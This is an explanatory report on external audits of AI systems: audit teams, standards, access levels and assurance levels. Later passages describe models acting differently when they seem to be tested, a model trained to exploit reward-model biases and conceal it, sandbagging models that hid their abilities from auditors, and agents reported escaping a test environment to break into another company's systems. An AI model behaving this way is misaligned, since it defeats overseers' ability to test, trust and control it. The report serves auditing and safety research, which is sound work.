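| Health lawyer | 3 | Does the hospital use the tool only for the purpose its approval covers? |
| Social researcher | 10 | When do nurses overrule the tool, and when do they work around it? |
| Two former patients, paid | 4 | What could we not explain to the nurse, and who noticed when we got worse? |

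The team learns more when its members combine their findings. Suppose the statistician finds that the tool ranked 12 of 300 urgent patients too low, which agrees with the vendor's figure of 96 per cent ranked correctly. The doctor reads the 12 files and sees that nine of the patients took beta blockers. The engineer discovers that the records system never sends the tool a list of medicines. The researcher learns that the night nurses already distrust the tool for heart patients, but nobody has told the day shift. The vendor's figure was accurate, but the hospital still has a dangerous fault. Until the vendor retrains the tool, nurses could rank patients on beta blockers themselves.

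The doctor comes from another hospital because a colleague might hesitate to write that the department had left patients at risk.

### A team for a frontier developer

Brundage and colleagues say that frontier audit teams need, at a minimum, deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. A team might, for example, have to check a developer's claims that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make such a weapon and that its safeguards stop most attempts at misuse.

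| Member | Question to answer |
|---|---|
| Lead auditor | What exactly does the developer claim, and what evidence would prove it wrong? |
| Evaluation scientist | Did the tests bring out everything the model can do? |
| Training specialist | Did test questions get into the training data, and what changed after the tests? |
| Safeguards tester | Can a patient attacker get past the filters over several weeks? |
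| Biosecurity specialist | Would the model's answers help in a laboratory, or do they only sound expert? |
| Information security specialist | Could an employee or an intruder steal the model or tamper with it? |
| Governance specialist with legal training | Who can delay the release, and has that person ever done so? |
| Interviewer trained in social research | What do junior safety staff think the developer's report left out? |

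If the audit also covers harm to ordinary users, the team needs a psychologist, because Brundage and colleagues list addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks to examine.

The evaluation scientist has perhaps the hardest job, because a model may behave differently during a test. Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, so the evaluator has to vary the identities and compare the answers. Otherwise, embedded evaluators who use a company account might see more cautious answers than the public gets.

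Few organisations employ all eight people. Brundage and colleagues expect much subcontracting in the next few years, such as a large professional services firm hiring a specialist evaluator. One lead auditor should then take responsibility for the whole audit and see the results of any security test the developer commissioned separately. Brundage and colleagues also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

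### What changed the findings of factory auditors

Evidence from factories that supply clothes, toys and electronics to foreign brands suggests that an audit team's make-up affects what it finds. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large audit firm conducted all the audits between 2004 and 2009, checking for child labour, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and similar violations. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare what different teams reported at the same factory. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

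| Difference between teams | Violations reported per audit |
|---|---|
| The best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses instead of two | About 1 more |
| Men and women together, compared with men only | Nearly 0.5 more (7%) |
| Women only, compared with men only | 0.35 more (6%) |
| A member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
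| A member had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| More members had trained in a certification scheme's standard | No clear difference |

More experience also raised the count, though each further year added less. Managers at audit firms told the researchers that experienced auditors learn, for example, how to tell that a factory employs children when none are there on the day of the audit. The firm's courses taught similar skills, such as how to interpret national labour law and spot a manipulated payroll. In interviews, auditors attributed the difference between male and female auditors to the fact that most factory workers are women, who talk more openly to other women, though some male managers find it hard to open up to a female auditor.

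The study's audit teams were not assigned at random, but the firm chose them mainly by language and availability, which makes a serious bias less likely. Nobody re-checked the factories, so some of the additional violations may reflect fussier auditors rather than more perceptive ones. The researchers could not test the explanations they heard in interviews. The effects are also modest, since a large difference in training, seven courses, was associated with only one more violation.

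The finding about training is still useful for AI audits, because the courses taught auditors to recognise particular deceptions, and learning to spot leakage in test data is much like learning to spot a false payroll. The finding about degrees applies less well to AI. Only 13 per cent of the teams had a member with a master's degree, and a doctorate in machine learning is surely more useful for auditing a frontier model than a master's degree is for checking fire exits. The finding about men and women probably applies to more than sex, so a team that interviews night nurses or disabled applicants should include somebody those people will talk to.

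### Checking a team before hiring it

Managers who hired factory auditors told Short and colleagues that they chose the audit firm with great care but mostly let it decide whom to send. The firms said that clients could influence that choice but very seldom tried. The hospital's contract should therefore name the people who will do the audit and require the hospital's consent to any replacement. Before signing, a hospital manager can ask each of them to describe a fault they found in a similar system and how they found it. People who have done such work usually answer in some detail.

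The easiest way for the hospital to check an audit firm's skills is to read its past reports. It should ask for two or three, including one on a system that did badly. A competent report gives the number of people in each group it compares, identifies the version tested and states what the team could not judge. If the firm has never reported a serious fault, or says that all its reports are confidential, the hospital should speak to former clients.

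A trial audit gives better evidence of skill, because even people with the same task and tools can perform very differently. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 students from one university course tried to provoke failures in generative AI, and their success varied substantially. Professionals may vary less, but the factory study suggests they vary too.

The hospital could ask an independent engineer to plant ten faults in a copy of the triage tool and its records, then pay each shortlisted firm to spend two days looking for them. The faults should require different skills to find, and could include a leaked entry, a wrong unit, a mismatched version number and a group too small to support the vendor's claim. To test interviewing, the hospital could have a nurse play a colleague who mentions the chest-pain trick only if asked about a busy night.

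Ten planted faults are enough to identify a weak team but not to rank two good ones. If the faults are equally hard, a team that finds 90 per cent of such faults on average has a 93 per cent chance of finding at least eight of the ten, while a team that finds 60 per cent has a 17 per cent chance. The hospital should also count false alarms, or it will reward a firm that objects to everything. Planted faults test only whether a team can find problems that the client's engineer could imagine.

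Certificates deserve less weight. Certification bodies must follow rules on their auditors' competence, but those rules did not prevent one of the worst failures of factory auditing. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Karachi met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Within weeks a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids. A manager who sees a certificate on an auditor's CV can ask which faults the course taught people to find, and plant one of those in the trial.

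## The standards an audit is measured against

The Karachi factory got its SA8000 certificate even though the standard forbade locked exits. Stricter rules for the inspection, or for the inspection firm, might have made a difference, but a stricter rule for factories would not have.

AI standards divide in the same way.

| What the standard governs | Question it answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
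| The system or the organisation behind it | What must the vendor do? | ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework, European standards for the AI Act |
| The audit | How much checking is enough, and how should the auditor word the result? | ISAE 3000, the criterion audit, AEF-1 |
| The auditing body | Who is fit to issue the result? | ISO/IEC 17021-1, ISO/IEC 42006 |

Sales brochures tend to blur the differences between these rows. A hospital manager who hears that a hiring tool "meets the ISO standard" should ask for the standard's number and look up what it covers.

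### What the vendor must do

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is usually the standard an AI company means when it claims ISO certification. It covers the company's management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines the company uses to control its AI. The company must assess its AI risks and decide how to treat them, assess the effects on people and society, audit itself, and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. But because the standard has to suit banks, hospitals and toymakers alike, it sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on how much a system's results may differ between men and women.

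ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment but gives little detail on how to do one. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, adds advice on timing, responsibilities and records. It is guidance, so a company can ignore much of it without failing any requirement, and a certificate of compliance with it would mean very little. Advai (2025), a company that tests AI systems, makes a common mistake when it writes in a blog post that ISO/IEC 42005 "requires" organisations to understand the harm they might cause.

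The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, is also voluntary and is free to download. It has four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under one "measure" item, organisations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The framework is a good checklist for planning an audit, but it has no pass mark, so the vendor whose tool selects women at 0.75 times the rate for men could satisfy that item by recording the figure. The framework's contents also depend partly on politics. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

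The EU's AI Act sets broad legal requirements for high-risk systems, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards that detail these requirements. Vendors don't have to follow the standards, but if they do, the authorities will presume that their systems meet the requirements the standards cover. This presumption applies only once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's official journal.

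The two bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the standards. In October 2025 they agreed to let late drafts skip a final vote, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. One draft, prEN 18286, covers the vendor's quality management, and others cover risk, data, bias, accuracy and cybersecurity. Vendors have therefore spent most of 2026 preparing from drafts. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties for hiring tools and similar systems to December 2027. ISO/IEC 42001 was a poor substitute because it is built around an organisation's own objectives, while the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights.

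Developers of frontier models mostly write their own requirements. In their frontier safety frameworks, they set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares these documents with international risk management standards and identifies where they agree and diverge. An auditor can usefully check whether a developer kept its promises, but a developer that promised very little will find such an audit easy to pass.

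### How much checking is enough

Accountants already use an international standard, ISAE 3000, to report on matters other than a company's accounts, such as carbon emissions. BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms, argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that the standard also suits AI and lacks only the right content.

ISAE 3000 gives each party a role. For the hiring tool, the vendor is the responsible party, the technician who calculates the selection rates is the measurer, the hospital is the engaging party, and the audit firm is the practitioner. The intended users are the people who will rely on the report. Identifying them at the start is worthwhile because a report that satisfies the vendor's lawyers may be useless to the managers who decide on interviews.

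The auditor can offer two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, recruiters followed the hospital's policy in all material respects". Limited assurance takes less work, and the auditor reports only that they found nothing to suggest that recruiters broke the policy. A hurried reader may not notice how much weaker the second statement is.

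Suppose the policy requires a recruiter to open every application that the tool ranks low, and recruiters skip 5 per cent of them. An auditor who interviews the head of recruitment and checks 20 of these applications at random has a 36 per cent chance of finding none that were skipped. If the auditor checks 60, the chance falls to 5 per cent. ISAE 3000 sets no sample size for limited or reasonable assurance, so the client should ask how many applications the auditor plans to check and how large a problem the sample could miss.

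The phrase "in all material respects" is harder to apply in AI audits than in financial ones. A mistake in the accounts is material if it could change an investor's decision, and auditors have rules of thumb for judging that from a company's profits. There is no equivalent rule for how many nurses a hiring system can wrongly reject before the error is material. Unless the parties agree on a number before the audit, the auditor will choose one alone.

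EU rules for platform audits require reasonable assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers. Neither standard guarantees that the auditor knows the technology. An accountant could follow the assurance standard ISAE 3000 faithfully and still miss test data that leaked into the training set.

### From a vague duty to a testable criterion

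An auditor cannot give reasonable assurance about a requirement that two honest people would read differently. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes the criterion audit to address this, drawing on experience of auditing hiring tools under New York City's law. The auditor checks the system against a set of verifiable conditions, and the system complies only if it meets all of them. Each condition must allow the auditor to form an unambiguous opinion from evidence they can get.

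The proposal also calls for public criteria, trained and accredited auditors, and publication of at least some of the results. ISO standards are a poor fit for public criteria because ISO sells them. A rejected applicant would have to buy the standard to learn what a certificate meant. European standards may become easier to obtain, because in 2024 the EU's highest court ruled in favour of public access to toy safety standards that supported EU law.

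The hospital's contract might say, "The vendor shall take reasonable steps to ensure that the tool is fair to women." Somebody has to define each part of that duty before an auditor can test it.

| Part of the duty | Decision |
|---|---|
| "the tool" | Version 4.2, with the cut-off score the hospital uses |
| "women" | Everyone who gave their sex as female on the form, including late applicants |
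| "fair" | The tool selects women at no less than 0.80 times the rate for men |
| Selection, which the duty leaves out | A recommendation to interview in person, so telephone calls do not count |
| Evidence, which the duty leaves out | The last 5,000 applications, which the auditor takes from the hospital's own records |
| "reasonable steps" | If the ratio falls below 0.80, the vendor tells the hospital within ten days and repairs or withdraws the tool within sixty |

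The tool's criterion then reads: "On the last 5,000 applications, version 4.2 recommends women for interview at no less than 0.80 times the rate for men." The tool's ratio is 0.75, so it fails. Without the rules on late applicants and telephone calls, a lenient auditor could have reached a ratio of 0.81.

The number of applications matters as much as the pass mark. A tool that selects 40 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women has a true ratio of 0.90. In a test on 200 men and 200 women, its measured ratio would fall below 0.80 by chance about 18 per cent of the time. With 2,500 of each, that would happen less than once in a thousand tests.

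Under ISAE 3000, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The hospital's criterion is reliable, since two teams with the same records should get the same ratio, and most applicants could understand it. But it is incomplete, because it does not measure how the tool treats the nurse who spent ten years caring for a parent. The audit needs a separate criterion for applicants like her. The auditor could submit 500 pairs of applications that differ only in a career gap like hers, and fail the tool if the gap lowers an applicant's ranking by more than two places in a hundred on average.

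No list of criteria will cover everything the word "fair" covers. The hospital should therefore keep the general duty in the contract alongside the criteria, so that it can still act on a harm nobody thought to test for.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits* allows the auditor either to run the tests (direct assessment) or to examine how well the vendor ran them (indirect verification). Verification is cheaper where the vendor has a competent internal audit team, but it carries a greater risk of rubber-stamping. For the hospital, the auditor could sensibly calculate the ratio directly and verify the vendor's records of repairs.

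The auditor has to know what the records cover. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to show whether its collection finished, what population it came from and what it leaves out. They describe a company that checked 3,413 public internet addresses and had to exclude 82 because the readings might have been partial. In 74 of those cases, the instrument had stopped at its own size limit. Such records could mislead a reader even if they were secure against tampering. Similarly, a hospital export that stops at 5,000 rows could mislead by omitting everybody who applied in December.

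### Standards from the evaluators of frontier models

A fixed criterion suits hiring tools because many vendors sell much the same product. Tests for frontier models go out of date much faster, so evaluators have concentrated on the conditions under which they test. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, but others have to set the pass mark. An evaluation could meet AEF-1 and still use a badly designed test.

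Governments are working on the same problem. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes outside evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI. It comes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The network was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since shifted its focus to the science of measurement.

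Developers have set out their own view of good practice through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method, and supply expertise the developer lacks. It recommends them "where appropriate", so a developer could follow the recommendation and still rarely use them.

Official guidance can be vague too. Ghanem and Al-Bander point to a 2026 British toolkit for public-sector AI that calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but doesn't specify how independent they must be. Under that wording, a colleague from another team in the same organization might qualify.

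### Who may issue the certificate

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of every kind of management system, including those for food safety and information security.

Under the older standard, a certifier may not sell consultancy on management systems. It must keep its staff away from any client they advised in the previous two years, and someone outside the audit team must decide whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier visits at least once a year after the first audit. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what the certifier's staff need to know about AI.

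These rules deal with conflicts of interest better than most contracts for AI audits do, but they have gaps. Ghanem and Al-Bander find that ISO/IEC 42006 addresses who controls the auditor, but not the risk that the auditor and the company it audits rely on the same AI model. The company also still chooses and pays its certifier.

National accreditation bodies check the certifiers, which raises the question of who checks the accreditation bodies. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* uses the accounting scholar Michael Power's term for this problem, the "regress of mistrust". The best response is to publish the criteria and results, so that readers don't have to take the whole chain on trust. A hospital can at least find out whether an accreditation body has approved the certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 specifically, since approval to certify food safety is not evidence of skill with AI.

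### A certified vendor with a harmful tool

Suppose the hiring vendor applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It has an AI policy, a risk register and a manager responsible for addressing bias. Before each release, it tests the tool at its recommended cut-off score. At that score, the tool selects 60 per cent of men and 50.4 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.84. This is above the vendor's own minimum of 0.80, so the manager approves the release. The certifier's auditors interview staff and read a sample of test records, which they find accurate and complete. The vendor has met the standard and receives its certificate.

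The hospital has fewer interview places than the vendor assumed, so it raises the cut-off. The tool now selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, and the ratio falls to 0.75. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 100 fewer women than men get an interview. The vendor's register also omits people who left work to care for a relative, because nobody at the company thought of them. Although no one has lied and the certificate remains valid, the tool harms women and these carers.

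The certifier had to judge whether the vendor managed its risks in an orderly way. It did not have to decide whether the tool was fair at this hospital, and it may never have examined the hospital's version. Because the certifier visits once a year, even a fault it could recognise might last for months. If the vendor updates its tool monthly, about a dozen versions will reach customers between visits.

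The certificate still has some value, because a vendor with a complaints process and a named manager will probably repair the fault faster than one with neither. The hospital should ask to see the certificate's scope and the vendor's list of excluded controls, then test the tool at its own cut-off score on its own applicants.

### Whether to wait for better standards

Some experts think compulsory audits should wait until the standards are mature, which is reasonable because the basics are not settled for frontier AI. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, find significant ambiguity about what to standardise, when, and who should do it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), responding to OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, notes that the measurement methods and the institutions to apply them have yet to be built.

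A poor standard can also do lasting harm, because vendors design their products to pass it and courts come to trust it, as one court did with the loose standard for DNA software.

But standards seldom mature without practice. NIST began comparing demographic groups in its face-recognition tests only after outsiders had shown why it should. Financial auditors changed their rules in 1939, a year after the American drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented about $19 million of stock and unpaid customer bills. Its auditors had followed accepted practice, which did not require them to visit the warehouses. If the United States had postponed audits until auditors agreed on the rules, they might not have learned that this requirement was missing. Investors lost money before the rules changed, though, and similar gaps in AI audits could harm people who never chose to take the risk.

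Waiting also has a downside. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI already gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Certifiers were already issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed.

The stronger worry about learning by doing is that if lenient firms keep winning business, a committee may later write down their methods as accepted practice. Audits are likely to produce good standards only if outsiders can read the criteria and results, and someone repeats a sample of the tests.

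Audits should therefore start now, with certificates to follow later. A regulator could publish provisional criteria for hiring tools, with an expiry date, and require vendors to report their ratios without a pass or fail. It could also have two firms test the same twenty tools. If the firms agree on nearly all of them, the measure is probably ready for a pass mark. If they disagree on half, the regulator has found the problem in a small trial. For frontier models, the same approach would mean publishing what evaluators tried and found, but not yet making any general statement that a model is safe.

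Better standards alone would not be enough. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, says that outside testing risks becoming "a checkbox exercise" unless it comes with a duty to fix the faults it reveals.

### The companies' plan for a standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to test the most powerful AI models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the body could also slow the industry down if necessary. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money.

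The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed that by September the three companies were discussing how to set up such a body. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. Rivals objected to the plan. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

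The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They then decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

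The comparison with FINRA is weaker without a government role. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and most American brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join. A frontier developer could presumably leave the new authority whenever its standards became inconvenient, and the reports did not describe any enforcement powers.

According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the planned authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, which might duplicate the work of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The group did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round,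 though the standards could apply to them if their models became capable enough.

One organisation would thus write the requirements for developers, influence how outsiders test them, and decide who may do the testing, using money from the developers. Financial regulation in the United States gives these jobs to different bodies. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, although the working group had not approached everyone on its list. She has obvious expertise, but METR might need a certificate from the authority she advised. The authority could reduce such conflicts by letting a separate body, with most of its members from outside the industry, approve auditors.

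Cohere's objection matters because large developers can afford expensive tests and could set requirements that a smaller competitor cannot meet. But the industry holds much of the relevant knowledge, and a standard written without its help might be unworkable. A fair test of the companies' intentions would be whether they publish drafts and let rivals, researchers and consumer groups vote on them. Standards could also come from other sources, including California's working groups. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices in carrying out its frontier AI law to have effects well beyond its borders.

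At the end of September, the White House announced a separate, voluntary agreement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted four commitments centred on internal controls and independent audits. The agreement includes Meta, which the planned authority would initially have left out.

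Under deadlines set in December, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who starts on time may spend the first month without settled standards to check against, and the standards due in January will be the company's own. The auditor should use that month to press for criteria that an outsider could test, and ask the company to publish them before anyone knows the results.

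## Access, testing and reporting in an external audit

A criterion is useful only if the auditor can get the evidence to test it. Gathering that evidence takes up most of an external audit, and the amount the auditee hands over limits what the auditor can conclude.

### Scope, evidence and interviews

The audit of the emergency department's triage tool begins with a letter in which the hospital, the vendor and the audit firm agree on the questions, the criteria and the dates. The scope is worth debating, because an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead its readers. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A frontier developer might offer its safest public model for audit while its staff use a riskier one internally, or it might relax a filter the week after the tests. For the triage tool, the most likely mistake is testing the software on the vendor's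 own computers, where every reading arrives on time and in the right unit.

The letter should also let the auditors widen the scope. At the start, nobody knew that the hospital's records system never sent the tool a list of medicines. A letter limited to "the accuracy of the software" would have given the auditors no right to examine the records system.

The auditors then send the vendor and the hospital an evidence request. It should be specific, such as "all changes to the tool since 1 March, with the test results for each", because a request for "documentation on model governance" will produce only general policies. When the auditors need a sample of patients, they should ask for the full list and draw the sample themselves. The vendor should promise not to keep the auditors' test cases or train on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding marker data to the tests so that an auditor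 can later check whether a model was trained on them.

If an auditee withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the auditee, a practice they take from financial auditing. For instance, if a vendor won't explain how it chose its test records, the auditor should give no weight to its 96 per cent result.

Documents mostly describe how people are supposed to use the tool, so the auditors also need interviews. "Tell me about the last patient you moved up the list" gets a fuller answer than "Do you ever overrule the tool?" Auditors can also find faults without running a test by asking several people the same question separately. For example, the vendor's engineer might say that nurses deal with missing temperatures, while the nurses say that the software does.

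Some early evidence suggests that a ready-made procedure helps with this work. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, with a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each role, a rubric for grading both the process and the results, and a report template. They tried these on a private firm's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts. They report that the procedure was usable in both places and revealed problems specific to each system.

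This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers ran both pilots themselves, so an ordinary audit firm might find the materials harder to use. The experts could only judge how usable the materials seemed, and there were no comparison audits of the same two systems without the procedure. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies, and found that assessors need room to adapt the procedure to each organisation.

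### What each level of access allows

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) uses three common terms for access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each word, and often the right to train a copy on new examples. White-box access covers all the model's internal workings. The paper treats access to training data and company documents separately, which is sensible because a company can give an evaluator a lot of one kind of access and little of another.

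| Access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often the system failed in these tests | Why it failed, or what it would do with very different inputs |
| Internal scores | How close the system came to failing, and whether a little training brings out a hidden ability | Where a behaviour came from |
| Model weights and training data | Whether test questions leaked into training, and what may have taught the model a behaviour | Whether customers get the same model, and how people use it |
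| Documents and staff | Whether the organisation followed its own procedures, and who decided what | Whether the system works |

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers can often only query a system, while a company's own teams may have full access to it. An auditor with only query access to a frontier model should at least ask for a version without refusal training. Otherwise, if the model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, the auditor can't tell whether it is unable to explain or only trained to refuse.

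How much deeper access helps an auditor depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) ran repeated simulations of three kinds of audit, varying the auditor's access, number of queries and computing power. When the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries and computing power usually helped much more than access to the model's internals, because the gap can be estimated from the outputs alone.

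In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final prediction did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries they made. Performance improved as auditors saw more of the model's internals.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models. The researchers scored each detector by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 50 per cent. A detector trained on 3,000 conversations scored 90 per cent using text and word probabilities alone. One trained on 100 conversations scored 92 per cent when it also used data from one internal layer of the model. But with full access and the most data, the score fell from 99 per cent on familiar lies to 67 per cent on kinds of lie that were not in the training data.

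The models in the first two tasks were tiny, and a better method might get more out of the same access. Still, the results suggest that a hiring vendor that refuses to show an auditor the inside of its model could offer many more test queries instead. The auditor would lose little when comparing selection rates, but should not accept this trade if they suspect the vendor of cheating.

Short deadlines also limit what an audit can find. Charnock and colleagues note that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Developers reply that long evaluations delay releases, and that a model may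 change while outsiders are still testing it. They also worry about theft, since the word probabilities a model produces can reveal details of its design. Evaluators can reduce that risk by working through a controlled connection or at the developer's offices.

Limited access restricted what an outside investigation could establish in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could study what the agents had done, but they could not test whether the main model involved would do it again because they could not query it.

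### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and method into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal scores, a few documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Yes |
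| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not deceiving anyone | Forecast for early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; millions of dollars a year | White-box access to all models, any staff member, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet; early 2027 at best |
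| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; millions of dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Not yet; late 2027 at best |

The forecasts date from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. METR's study of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, but it covered the pace of research rather than the whole company.

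The largest step on the scale is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Auditors at the lower two levels can catch carelessness, such as a skipped safety test or a favourable result picked out of several, but they are unlikely to catch a company that deliberately deceives them, for example by leaving a training run out of its records. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the auditee to pay for the audit, and no fund for this exists in frontier AI. AAL-4 draws on the verification of arms control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues think it might one day be needed to check an agreement between the United States and China.

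They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A buyer should draw only limited conclusions from an AAL-1 result. In one of their sample conclusions, a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They concede that people in some other fields would not call such a limited exercise an audit.

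### Looking for a hidden objective

In 2025 researchers led by Samuel Marks of Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a deliberately hidden fault in a language model. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges and has its own biases. One group trained a language model to exploit those biases and not to admit doing so. Teams that did not know this objective then investigated the model by testing its behaviour, examining its internal workings and searching its training data.

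*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. Goyal and colleagues add that the unsuccessful team could only query the model, so it also lacked the weights. The exercise therefore can't show which kind of access explains the result, and a single failure could also be bad luck.

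Later exercises were harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, which means hiding their abilities during tests, and three were not but had unusual behaviours meant to confuse the auditors. The auditing team spent 160 person-hours testing the models' behaviour and examining their internal workings. It classified one model correctly, wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging and missing one that was. After 80 more person-hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

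Sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, though it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. An auditor who needs to know what a model can do should therefore ask for the right to train a copy of it.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them repeat the exercise on 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Using ordinary chat, the agent included the right behaviour among its ten guesses in 35.5 per cent of runs. With its best tool, that rose to 58 per cent. The tool had another model write varied passages, which the target then continued as plain text outside the chat format. Tools for looking inside the model did less well. On the models hardest to audit, the average across all tools was 22 per cent. The agent ran on Claude Haiku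 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might use the tools better.

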